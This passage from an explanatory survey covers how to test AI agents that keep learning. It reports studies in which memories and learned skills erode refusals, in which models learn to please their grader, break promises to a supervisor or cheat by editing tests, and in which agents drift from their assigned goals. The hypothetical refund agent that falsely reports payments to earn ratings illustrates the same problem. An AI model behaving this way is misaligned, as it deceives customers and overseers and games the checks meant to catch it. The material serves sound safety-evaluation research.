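These figures are also weak evidence about the model's own decisions, because the developers' tests mostly replace the model with scripted replies. Huo and colleagues point out that code coverage does not show which tool sequences, memory states or delegation patterns the tests have exercised. There is no widely accepted standard for these, so each team has to decide when it has tested enough.

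### When learning changes the tree

The counts for BDI agents describe a fixed program, because Winikoff and Cranefield's agents choose among plans and recover from failures but never learn a new plan. If the refund agent learns to offer store credit as a third way to return the money, its tree grows from 6 possible runs to 21. Only four of the original six remain, because the two that ended in failure now continue with store credit. In the tree with 62 actions, adding one plan with a single action to one of the lowest goals can raise the total from about 25 trillion runs to 89 trillion.

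Rewriting a plan can make old test results out of date even if the number of runs stays the same. If the agent changes how it sends bank transfers, there are still six runs, but the results are out of date for the five that include a transfer. The change doesn't affect the run in which the card refund succeeds at once.

Some learning adds no paths. If the agent only learns to try the bank transfer first, it stays within the original six runs, since the count allows either order. A suite that covered every path still does, but the runs now occur with different frequencies, so an earlier estimate of the failure rate may be wrong.

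A tester can count an agent's paths again after an update if the agent stores what it learns as explicit plans, but a language-model agent usually has no such plans to count. The tester also can't safely use one request to represent a group of similar ones, as is common in ordinary testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* explains that two prompts that seem to belong to the same class may lead an agent to behave differently.

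### Estimating the paths nobody has seen

For language-model agents, *AgentAssay* defines a path as the sequence of actions in a run, together with the tool used at each step. Since nobody can list all the paths in advance, it estimates their number with the Chao1 formula, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have observed. If the tests reveal $d$ different paths, of which $f_1$ appear exactly once and $f_2$ exactly twice, the estimated total is

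$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

If many paths have appeared only once in testing, the tests have probably missed others. Few unseen paths are likely to remain once nearly every path seen so far has appeared several times.

Suppose the shop runs its agent on 200 randomly chosen requests and sees 30 different paths, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The estimated total is

$$30 + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 6} = 42,$$

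so the tests have covered about 71% of the paths, and about 12 remain unseen. The estimate is best read as a minimum, because extremely rare paths may leave no trace in the sample. The formula also fails if no path has appeared exactly twice, since it would then divide by zero.

The estimated coverage can fall as testing continues. If the next run reveals another new path, the tests will have found 31 paths, 13 of them only once. The estimated total then rises to about 45, and estimated coverage drops to 69%. It drops because the new path suggests that there are more left to find, not because the tests have become worse.

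How often the unseen paths occur may matter more to the shop than how many there are. A rule developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of this frequency by dividing the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of runs. Here that is 12/200, or 6%. At 500 refunds a day, about 30 would follow a path that the testers had never seen.

Both estimates assume that every run is an independent sample of the same agent's behaviour. If the agent learns during the tests, the estimated number of paths can be too high. Suppose 8 of the 12 paths seen once occurred on the first morning, and the agent then learned to avoid them. The formula still counts them as evidence of undiscovered paths. Without them, and with the other counts unchanged, the estimate is 22 + 4²/12, or about 23 paths instead of 42.

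The sample can also make the tests look more complete than they are. Suppose the agent uses 20 paths in the first hundred runs, learns from those runs, and uses 20 different paths in the next hundred. If each path appears at least three times, the sample gives no sign that any are missing, but the agent's next update could introduce 20 more.

As with repeated tests, the shop can avoid both errors by doing all 200 runs on a read-only copy, but the estimate then applies only to that copy.

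## Whether a passed test still counts after the agent has learned

Customers deal with later versions of the tested agent, and these may have developed a serious fault after the test. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how learning affects the safety of agents.

### From the tested agent to the agent in use

Let $A_t$ be the tested agent and $A_{t+k}$ the agent in use $k$ updates later. The tester can examine $A_t$ and may know how it learns, but the tasks and feedback that will produce $A_{t+k}$ have not happened yet. Test results for $A_t$ are therefore evidence about $A_{t+k}$ only if the tester also makes an assumption about how far learning can change the agent.

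Suppose each update has an independent 1% chance of breaking a property, and later updates never repair it. The property then survives $k$ updates with probability $0.99^k$. This falls to one half after 69 updates and to about 37% after 100, which is a little over three months of daily updates. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to gradual decline. An agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation has lost about 40% after 50 generations, even though each loss is too small to trigger an alarm.

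Real updates are unlikely to be independent. An agent that has stored one unjustified refund as a success may consult it in the next doubtful case, which makes a second bad entry more likely. The risk also differs between shops. Suppose customer feedback never misleads the agent in half of all shops, while the other half face a 2% risk per update. The average risk at the start is still 1%, but 57% of the agents keep the property for 100 updates, compared with 37% if every shop had a 1% risk. Only 13% keep it in the riskier shops, and a shop may not know which kind it is.

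Testing $A_t$ more thoroughly does not measure the risk per update. To show with 95% confidence that this risk is below 1%, the shop would have to observe about 300 updates with no break in any of them, and it would still be assuming that future updates resemble past ones.

### What Shao and colleagues found

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm from changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. Changes to memory caused the largest fall in safety. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write malicious programs with and without these strategies. The model's weights were the same throughout, but with the strategies the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of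 requests for which it produced the malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Another experiment closely resembles the invented refund team. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored its experiences. The researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. With only ten queries per test, each answer changes the result by ten percentage points, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. But the logs suggest a specific cause, and there was no sign of the collapse in the test at round 50.

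Changes to the model had a more gradual effect. In one method of self-training, a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. The researchers ran it for 200 steps and tested the model every ten. Safety declined over the whole period, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures. Afterwards, it stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

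For workflows, the researchers used a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's steps. After 20 rounds on ordinary coding tasks, the program had replaced a single attempt with three attempts and a final step that picks the best. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, and a refusal contains little detail. If the three attempts were independent and the final step always chose an answer over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$ of the time. That is close to the measured rate, though attempts at the same request are probably not independent.

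In the tool experiments, agents first wrote a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then met a similar task with a security risk, such as an archive with a maliciously crafted file path. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. When the researchers offered agents public software projects with hidden malicious code, the best model rejected only 7.3% of them. These results show that new tools are risky, but not that the agents had become less careful with experience, because there was no earlier measurement to compare them with.

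The researchers also tried simple remedies:

| Remedy | Measure | Before the remedy | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the coding agent that its memories are only for reference | Refusal of malicious requests | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Give a self-trained model extra safety training | Safe responses | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Add a safety instruction to the step that picks an answer | Refusal of malicious requests | 5.6% | 13.1% |
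| Tell the agent to check public projects for danger | Rejection of malicious projects (best model) | 7.3% | 69.0% |

None of the first three repairs restored the safety the agent had before it learned. A shop that uses one of them still has to test its agent again.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

An agent can become less safe even if all its experience comes from legitimate work. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven language models collect experience from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. The model's weights never changed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured how many they carried out. These are the results for four of the models, before and after learning:

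| Model | Browser tasks | Other web tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Some of these rises are small enough to be due to chance, since the browser benchmark has only 100 tasks. But the rate rose in all 21 comparisons between a model and its earlier version, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

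Memories lengthen the prompt, which can itself harm a model's performance. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same average length. When the agent kept learning during use, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with its memories and 38% with the extra instructions, compared with 37% at the start. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories. A typical entry advises the agent to locate a lamp before trying to switch it on, which helps it finish a task but gives it no reason to refuse a harmful one.

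The researchers also read cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 39% of the household cases for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's answer. The agent had previously seemed safe partly because it failed to produce a usable plan. This gives testers reason to question the original result as well as the later one, because a safety score can include harmful tasks that the agent attempted but failed to complete. Recording refusals separately from failed attempts would show how much the score is likely to fall as the agent becomes more competent.

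In most of the runs, the rate of harmful actions rose early and then levelled off without returning to its starting point. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, the rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. If every step had made 1% of the remaining safe responses unsafe, almost no safe responses would have been left. Constant compounding is evidently a poor model of this agent, and a shop that relied on it would expect too few harmful actions in the first weeks and too many later.

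In use, an agent would also receive harmful requests. When the researchers added memories of refusing such requests, harmful actions rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. A refund agent could likewise regain a good score on fraudulent claims by turning away honest customers, so the repeated tests need to include both fraudulent and honest claims.

### When learning did not reduce safety

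Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that training Qwen2.5 models by trial and error left their safety about the same. The models learned from mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. On five sets of harmful requests, their share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, whereas it rose by nearly 25 points in models that had learned by imitating written solutions. There were exceptions to the average fall, including one model trained by trial and error that went from 9.9% harmful answers to 15.7% on the largest set.

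Cho and colleagues also explain when safety should survive. Let $p(r)$ be the original probability of a type of response $r$, and $g(r)$ the chance that it earns the reward. Training that rewards success and penalises departures from the original model ideally leads to

$$p^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If success has no statistical connection with safety, the training makes successful responses more common without changing the proportion that are safe.

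The refund agent shows what happens when there is a connection. Suppose it rejects 90% of unreasonable claims and pays the other 10%. Customers give a good rating to 40% of rejections and 90% of payments. If the agent learned from these ratings by the formula, it would reject only 77% of such claims with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 6% with a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. An agent that changes its memory instead of its weights doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it has the same incentive if it keeps whatever got a good rating.

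The theory assumes that training reaches its ideal end point, and in practice a checkable reward does not guarantee that a model stays safe. Shao and colleagues studied self-trained models that also learned from problems a program could check, and those models became less safe. These models invented their own problems, whereas Cho and colleagues trained theirs on a fixed set, but neither group tested whether this explains the different results.

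A more recent experiment suggests that learning from ordinary work is much less likely to lead to harm than learning from malicious tasks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for turning past tasks into reusable skills. Each agent did nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones. The researchers then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved an unsafe skill, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 did harm in that session. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones during learning, the average rate of harm in the new session dropped from 13.1% to 1.5%.

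This result and that of Zhao and colleagues can both be true of one agent, though they seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent obeys harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues tested whether it does harm without being asked. After a month of honest customers, the refund agent might still treat honest customers well but be easier for a fraudster to persuade.

### Constructed memories and older models

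Much of the evidence comes from memories that researchers wrote themselves. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. Seven models given these histories acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and none did so without them. *MemEvoBench* (2026) similarly uses a constructed mix of correct and misleading memories, covering 36 types of risk in seven domains.

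Experiments like these measure what an agent does with a bad memory, but they can't measure how often it would acquire one. For the shop, the chance of harm on a given claim is roughly

$$P(\text{bad memory exists}) \times P(\text{agent retrieves it}) \times P(\text{agent follows it}).$$

If there is a 10% chance that the shop's agent holds such a memory, the agent would retrieve it for 5% of claims, and the last factor is 71.8%, the overall chance is about 0.36%, or one claim in 280. The 10% and 5% are invented, and the shop would have to estimate its own figures from the agent's records.

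The agents that Mao and colleagues tested wrote their own skills, which is more realistic, but half of their learning tasks were malicious. A shop would see that proportion only under a sustained attack. Still, a few malicious tasks might be enough to make an agent more harmful. In two of the combinations, the rate of harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The starting rate of 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average for harmless experience, so the increase is more informative than the absolute rates.

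All these studies used models older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. So far, learning has made agents less safe across model generations. Zhao and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o and in the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Mao and colleagues found harmful skills in agents that ran on MiniMax-M2.7, a 2026 model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reran memory and tool tests to compare models with and without this kind of learning. The size of the effect is much less predictable. With the hand-written histories, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled of the seven models despite its strong abilities, and GPT-5 was the least. A shop with a newer model can reasonably expect that learning could make its agent less safe, but it can't predict by how much from the published percentages.

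### Tracing a failure and checking the repair

The shop can tell from a falling score that something has gone wrong, but not what to remove. Chen and colleagues argue that tests over time should identify the update that caused a failure, show whether removing it fixes later behaviour, and check whether the failure returns once learning resumes. They find little research on the last two.

Suppose the refund agent pays an unreasonable claim that it would have rejected 64 updates ago. If the shop saved a snapshot after every update, it can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Six rounds will find the update after which the agent began paying such claims, provided the behaviour persisted once it appeared. A language model's answers vary, so each snapshot must be tested several times. Earlier updates may also have contributed to the change.

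Next, the shop deletes the suspect memory from a copy of the current agent and tries the claim again. The agent may still pay, because it has since turned the memory into a general rule or a skill. Chen and colleagues call for repairs that include everything derived from the original memory. They cite an attack called SkillJack. Of the SkillJack attacks that worked through a learned skill, 80% still succeeded after the source record was deleted. An agent's memory therefore needs to record where each rule came from, so that people can tell what else to delete.

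Even a complete repair may not last, since customers will keep rating generous refunds highly. Chen and colleagues propose letting the repaired agent learn for a set number of updates and then repeating the same tests. If the failure comes back, the shop has to change the feedback or the learning method, because the agent would relearn the failure if the shop only deleted another memory.

For the repeated tests, they suggest a fixed set of probes and a measure called boundary drift, the distance between the agent's decisions on these probes before and after learning. If $\mathbf{b}(A)$ is the list of decisions that agent $A$ makes, the drift is

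$$d\big(\mathbf{b}(A_0), \mathbf{b}(A_t)\big).$$

If drift is a simple count of changed decisions across 100 claims, an agent that starts paying six fraudulent claims and starts rejecting six others has a drift of 12, even though the total number of fraudulent claims it pays might not have changed. Drift does not show whether a change is good or bad, so somebody has to look at the claims whose decisions changed. The survey also recommends separate trials for ordinary experience and for deliberately planted updates, so that the shop can tell whether an agent is corrupting itself or is under attack. These measures are proposals and are not yet established.

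### When to test again

Fixed intervals are the simplest schedule. Frequent tests cost money, while rare ones leave a faulty agent in service for longer. Let $C$ be the cost of a round of tests, $q$ the chance that an update breaks something, and $L$ the shop's loss per update while the fault goes unnoticed. With $m$ updates between tests, a fault lasts about $m/2$ updates on average, so the cost per update is roughly

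$$\frac{C}{m} + \frac{qLm}{2}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad m = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{qL}}.$$

If a round of tests costs $150, each update has a 1% risk of introducing a fault, and a fault costs $75 per update until it is found, the best interval between rounds is 20 updates. The formula assumes that the risk is constant and that the tests catch every fault. Several studies found that most of the change came early, so the shop should test more often at first.

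The refund agent that collapsed at round 60 is a reason to test after certain events as well. One rating was apparently enough to change its behaviour, and a calendar would catch that only by luck. Sensible triggers for the refund team include:

- a new tool or a change to the workflow
- a stored success that contradicts the shop's policy, such as a high rating for an unjustified refund
- a sudden change in how often the agent pays, refuses or asks for help
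- a repair, or a return to an earlier version.

The number of runs needed depends on how large a decline the shop wants to catch. By the formula for comparing two versions, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, about a dozen runs of each version would reveal a fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%. Detecting a rise in harmful actions from 52% to 55% would take about 4,700 runs of each version. The shop can therefore run a small suite after every suspicious update to catch a collapse, and a large one occasionally to catch slow decline.

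### What to freeze and what to enforce

The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study became less safe even though their weights were fixed, which confirms that a release has to freeze more than the model. But freezing the memory too does not make an agent safe. For the results in the table, the agents had collected all their experience beforehand and their memories did not change during the tests, much like a frozen release that contains lessons from earlier work. Freezing gives the shop time to find the damage before it affects customers, but only if the shop tests the new version on fraudulent claims as well as ordinary ones. It needs those tests even when the agent's experience comes from honest customers.

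A shop that wants its agent to keep learning some things while in use could let it record new facts but freeze its procedures. A note that a courier is running late would take effect at once, while a new rule about when to pay would have to be tested first. This division is plausible because the studies trace much of the harm to memories about how to act, but none of them tested it.

Another option is to check each lesson before the agent keeps it. Mao and colleagues built a system that removes unsafe steps from new skills and retires skills that later cause harm. For two learning methods on one agent, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, which is still far from a guarantee of safety, and task completion fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that tried to preserve useful steps had 5.3% harm and completed 52.0% of tasks. A comparison system that judged skills only by their usefulness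 reduced harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%, so much of the benefit may come from removing poor skills of any kind.

The shop still needs a shield against failures it can't tolerate even once, such as double refunds. The collapse of the customer-service agent suggests further rules, such as a ban on refunds that the customer has not requested and a daily limit on the total paid without human approval. Neither rule teaches the agent to judge an unreasonable claim correctly, but a limit reduces the loss from each day of bad judgement. By the formula above, cutting that loss to a quarter lets the shop double the interval between tests.

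## Whether tests can show what motivates an agent

When the refund agent starts paying unreasonable claims, it may have misunderstood the shop's policy, or it may understand the policy but care more about its ratings. It fails the same test in both cases, but a clearer policy would help only if it had misunderstood. Researchers disagree about whether tests can distinguish these explanations, and about whether testers need to try.

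### Goals and the motivations behind them

Agent theory distinguishes an agent's goals from what led it to adopt them. *Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) describes a hierarchy of objects, agents and autonomous agents. An agent is an object with goals, and an autonomous agent is an agent with motivations, which generate its goals. In the shop, the payment software is an object until the customer-service agent uses it to refund a customer, which gives the software a goal and makes it an agent. The customer-service agent is autonomous if its motivations lead it to set its own goals. For example, a motivation to limit the shop's losses might lead it to investigate why one courier loses so many parcels, even though nobody assigned it that goal.

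Motivated reinforcement learning adds a drive, such as curiosity, to learning by trial and error. Merrick (2007) applied it to game characters in *Modeling motivation for adaptive nonplayer characters in dynamic computer game worlds*. *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Merrick and Maher, 2009) describes a design in which models of curiosity, interest and competence let a character pick its own next task. The character then learns a cycle of behaviour that performs the task. Merrick (2010) compared four ways of motivating a Lego robot and found that it explored differently depending on whether it sought novelty, interest or competence.

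A test written for one goal can become wrong when the shop's priorities change or when an agent sets its own goals. Suppose the shop requires the refund agent to settle a simple claim in three messages. If the agent decides to investigate the courier, it asks for a photograph of the parcel label and needs five messages, so it fails a test of that requirement.

The shop can repair the test by applying the limit of three messages only while the agent's goal is to settle the claim. It then needs another test for the choice of goal, such as "never start an investigation while customers are waiting". For both tests, the tester must know which goal the agent holds. In a BDI agent, the tester can read the goal from the program. An agent based on a language model may write down a plan, but the plan may not match what determines its actions.

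### One behaviour, two motives

Even a tester who knows an agent's current goal may not know the motive behind it. Suppose one refund agent wants satisfied customers and another wants high ratings. Satisfied customers usually give high ratings, so both agents pay valid claims promptly, answer politely and pass every ordinary test. Repeating those tests doesn't show which motive an agent has, because both agents behave alike.

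An agent that wants satisfied customers and one that wants high ratings behave differently when a customer can be pleased now and disappointed later. Suppose the payment provider has not confirmed a refund, and the shop sends its rating form as soon as the chat ends. The first agent explains the delay, while the second says the money has arrived, because the customer will discover the truth only after filling in the form. Such requests may be too rare for a random sample to include one.

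The tester can construct the situation instead of waiting for it. The shop takes 200 claims with unconfirmed payments and gives each one to two fresh copies of the agent. One copy learns that the rating form will go out immediately, and the other that it will go out after the payment settles. Suppose the agent falsely reports a payment in 60 of the 200 chats with an immediate form, but in only 10 of the 200 with a late one. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference, so the timing of the form must affect what the agent tells customers.

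That is evidence of a concern for ratings, though an agent may also treat ratings as a sign of what customers want, and respond to them for the customers' sake. To separate the two motives, the tester has to set ratings against customers and then swap their preferences:

| What the copy believes | If it puts customers first | If it puts ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| The rating software favours short replies, but customers prefer detailed ones | Detailed replies | Short replies |
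| The rating software favours detailed replies, but customers prefer short ones | Short replies | Detailed replies |

An agent that tends to write briefly will do so in both copies, so comparing them cancels out the habit. If 80% of replies are short in the first copy and 30% in the second, the agent follows the ratings by a margin of 50 percentage points.

### Measuring how far a model sides with its grader

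*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this swapped design to language models trained by reinforcement learning. In such training, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and the model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers intended, which the paper calls reward-seeking. The paper measures this by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

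The researchers instilled those beliefs by training copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as if the belief were true. The documents described only what each party preferred, because the copies could have imitated any description of AI models acting on those preferences. Putting the beliefs in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

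Most of the beliefs concerned trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In one copy the grader preferred a feature and an opposing party, such as the users, preferred its alternative. In the other copy the preferences were the other way round. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of answers with the feature in these two copies, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

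A positive value means that the model followed the grader. This scale, called log-odds, makes it easier to compare features that start out common with ones that start out rare, since a feature already present in 98% of answers can rise by at most two percentage points. For the refund agent above, the difference between 80% and 30% is about 2.2 in log-odds.

An earlier version of the experiment, which taught each copy the preference of only one party, failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. It is harder to reason this way when the preferences of two parties directly conflict.

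To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users favoured the grader slightly on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and training moved it towards users without reversing that preference. If they are right, the measure is more reliable for detecting a change in a model than for identifying which party it favours overall.

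### How the preference for the grader grew

The main experiment compared four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at better capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that they had just become better at absorbing documents of any kind. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others.

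The researchers then moved from style to honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other copy these preferences were reversed. This is how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

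| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late copy that expected a reward for honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, so a tester who saw only that copy might well approve it. In a task that tempted it to falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint also responded strongly to beliefs about the grader. The documents did not create the dishonesty, since the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

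Two models that the researchers did not train provide further evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied them, and both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one style feature, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Since the documents never mentioned this way of cheating, the cheating models had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests.

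The rise during training is less certain, because it comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, or the invented documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively, and they warn that a result of zero on a new model could mean either. Training runs may also differ from one another. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try at the start.

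### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A theory of which traits spread during training could help explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, using the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

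A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training has 12 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds. A narrow trick works on one kind of task, while reward-seeking works on all kinds but starts with a hundredth of the trick's weight. If every round uses the trick's kind of task, both strategies double 12 times and the trick stays 100 times ahead. If the rounds are split evenly among four kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick doubles only three times. Reward-seeking still doubles 12 times and finishes with about five times the weight of any one trick.

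*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis that the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training tasks must be for it to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Both calculations are simpler than real training, where strategies rarely carry over perfectly from one task to another. Still, if the shop trains its agent on ratings from refunds, exchanges and complaints to make it more versatile, the training may also strengthen the one strategy that works in all three, pleasing whoever gives the rating.

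### Goal drift

An agent can also depart from its goal during a single long session, without further training. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated investment firm. Each agent was instructed either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and stakeholder emails that put pressure on it to pursue the opposite goal, though none contained a direct instruction to switch. In other runs, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a time and then return to its own.

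The researchers compared each agent's run with a baseline run without such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its available budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. A separate score measured whether the agent failed to sell unsuitable stocks after a temporary goal ended.

All four models drifted to some extent. Under pressure, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when simple instructions told them to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions. Instructions that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. With these instructions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) in the hardest setting.

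Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their score depends on the agent's current holdings, so an agent can recover from an earlier lapse:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the amount in stocks that suit the agent's goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ the amount in stocks that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the whole budget. An agent with 70% of its budget in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.3.

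Under the original pressures, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched on, usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably corrected the drift, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer history that included a temporary goal. Most of the others bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held.

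An agent's own past can have the same effect. When the researchers changed the goal in the instructions partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. Experiments in a simulated emergency room suggested that the influence of inherited history varies greatly with the setting. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these and may resist drift better. Before a new version of the refund agent takes over open cases, a shop can easily check this by testing it on case histories in which the old version had begun to overpay.

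An agent can have a high drift score even if its motives haven't changed. GPT-5-mini drifted when its instructions did not explicitly count existing stocks as part of the budget and stopped once they did, so its apparent drift was probably a misunderstanding. Other agents may have copied the pattern of earlier steps, which Arike and colleagues found more likely as the history grew longer. A simple test of obedience also did not predict which models would drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its original instructions when a user contradicted them, yet it often inherited drift.

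### Whether testers need to know the motive

Arike and colleagues deliberately leave motives aside. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating a complex system as if it had goals can help predict its behaviour, and they make no claims about what happens inside the model. They score the agent's trades because its own account of its motives may be false. This approach is attractive for the shop, which loses money through bad refunds whatever the reason for them. A cap on daily refunds limits those losses regardless of the agent's motive, and soft goals such as fairness can be scored from results alone.

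Those who want to know the motive reply that behavioural tests cover only the situations testers included, while knowing an agent's motive helps to predict what it will do in others. Some of those situations are too dangerous to stage. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) focuses on cases where an AI system would have a real chance of successfully acting against its developers. A tester can imitate such a case, but a capable agent may notice the imitation and behave well because of it. Tests of current models may also reveal little about their successors. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives this as a reason for prioritising research on how such behaviour arises over further evaluations.

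But claims about motives also have to generalise from a limited set of tests. Højmark and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, because a model might pursue the grader's approval when it writes code but not when it chats with customers. A supporter of behavioural testing would therefore tell the shop to add the case of the unconfirmed payment to its tests and check real chats for false reports, and not to speculate about the agent's character.

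The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests, because the swapped test is also a test of behaviour, one that varies the agent's beliefs as well as its situation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines intention causally and uses the definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. The results for the late o3 checkpoint are a good reason to include tests that vary beliefs, since a suite in which honesty always appeared to be rewarded would have missed most of the checkpoint's broken promises.

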